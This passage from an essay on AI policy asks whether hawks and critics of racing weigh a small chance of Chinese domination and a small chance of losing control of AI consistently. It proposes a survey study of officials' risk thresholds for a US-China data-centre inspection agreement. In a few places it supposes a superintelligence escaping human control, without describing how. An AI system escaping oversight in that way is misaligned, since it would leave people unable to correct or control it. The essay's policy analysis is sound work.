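An aversion to betrayal doesn't fit neatly into either definition in this debate. A person who has it may estimate the odds perfectly, so it isn't bias. It is a reasonable preference for someone playing with her own $10. It is harder to defend in an official, whose dread of having trusted the wrong government may lead her to turn down an agreement that would make millions of people safer. Deliberate cheating could also do more material harm than an accident, for example if it showed that the rival would cheat again, which would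 be a sound reason for more caution.

Economists dispute whether the experiment measures betrayal aversion. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, argue that participants' answers can depend on their beliefs and on how they feel about unknown odds. Participants are supposed to decide separately what they would do at each possible chance of success, but they name one figure before they learn the real chance, and many probably think about the gamble as a whole. Using another method that controlled for this, Li and colleagues found no betrayal aversion, but people had more trouble distinguishing between different probabilities when the outcome depended on whether someone was trustworthy. By contrast, *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* varied how players' uncertainty was resolved and found substantial betrayal aversion.

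The comparison could still be useful in AI policy. Researchers could ask officials what chance of success an agreement to limit AI training would need before they would sign it. Half the officials would read that the agreement might fail because China cheated, and half that it might fail because broken monitoring equipment let a private company cheat. If the stated harm was the same and the officials who read about China demanded better odds, they would be reacting to something other than the harm.

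### Weighing domination and loss of control alike

Researchers can also check, without an experiment, whether people treat small risks consistently. Hawks who would make a major effort to prevent a small chance of permanent domination by China should give the same weight to a small chance of losing control of AI. People who want to slow AI down because of a small chance of losing control should also take seriously a small chance that a rival would exploit the delay.

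Suppose a hawk supports a crash programme if there is at least a 5% chance that China will otherwise dominate the United States, but supports an equally expensive safety programme only if the chance of losing control of AI is at least 50%. If each programme would prevent the disaster it was meant for, her thresholds imply that domination is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while loss of control is only as bad as a false alarm. She is therefore treating domination as 19 times as bad as loss of control, which few people would say if asked directly.

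A critic of racing who used the opposite thresholds would be treating loss of control as 19 times worse than domination. That is easier to defend if he expects loss of control to kill everyone, but he should say so rather than dismiss fears of China as speculation.

Different thresholds can be consistent if the remedies differ. A hawk might think a crash programme would probably prevent domination, while a safety delay would achieve little because China would build a dangerous system anyway. A critic might think the crash programme would provoke China and make domination more likely. The check can't show which of them is right, but it requires each to state an assumption about severity, drawbacks or effectiveness that others can examine.

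People should also apply the same standard of evidence to both dangers. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence would escape human control or that China would use one to dominate the world. An official who demands proof of one danger but plans for the worst case of the other should justify the difference. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a hawk, and Rendall and colleagues, who criticize racing, do better by this standard because they treat both dangers as serious.

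Someone can pass the consistency check and still be biased, for example by exaggerating every danger equally or by ignoring them all.

### A study that researchers could run now

The studies above tested judgments about economic growth, world affairs and small sums of money, not AI policy. Only parts of their methods have been applied to AI. Thousands of AI researchers have been surveyed on how likely a catastrophe is, but separating bias from sound caution also requires an action threshold, the probability at which action is justified. Comparing past claims about Chinese models with later results is a crude way to score forecasts, and a handful of claims selected afterwards can't establish a bias.

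A single study could combine most of the methods. Military colleges would be a good place to run it, because more than 90% of officials in most of Jeffrey Friedman's groups took part when he offered them feedback on their own judgment. Researchers should also recruit people who work on AI safety, to see whether they apply their standards consistently to China. The study could have five steps:

1. Everyone reads the same draft agreement, under which the United States and China would each let inspectors monitor their largest AI data centres. All participants learn that experts from both countries have approved the text. At random, half read that American officials wrote the first draft and half that Chinese officials did.
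2. Participants estimate the chance that China would secretly break the agreement within two years. A random half estimate the chance that it would *not*, to correct for the effect of wording.
3. They state the highest chance of cheating at which they would still sign, and how much worse it would be to sign and be cheated than to reject an agreement that China would have kept.
4. They answer matching questions about an American AI project that might escape control, with the same stated costs and the same chance that precautions would work.
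5. They make 30 forecasts about Chinese AI that researchers can check within a year, such as how far behind the best Chinese open model will be on a given date. Six months later they see new evidence and revise the forecasts that are still open.

The pattern of answers would be more informative than any one of them.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Estimates of cheating are the same for both authors, and participants would sign only if the chance were very low | Caution |
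| Estimates of cheating are higher when China wrote the draft | Bias, in at least one of the two groups |
| Estimates are the same, but participants accept less risk when China wrote the draft | Dislike of the source, or fear of betrayal |
| Forecasts are too alarming on average and barely change after reassuring news | Bias |
| Participants accept far less risk from China than from AI, and give no reason | A double standard |

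The study could be modest in size. If participants' estimates typically varied by about 25 percentage points around the average, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect with 100 people per draft. Even a 5-point effect could matter for an official whose estimate was close to her threshold, but detecting it would take about 400 people per draft.

The researchers should publish their predictions and method of analysis before they begin, so that neither hawks nor doves can reinterpret the results afterwards. They should also promise participants anonymity. As Tetlock and Mellers note, few politicians want to admit that they would tolerate any chance of missing a radiological attack on an American city, although tolerating none would mean accepting an unlimited number of false alarms. Officials would probably be just as reluctant to say publicly what risk of Chinese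 cheating they would accept.
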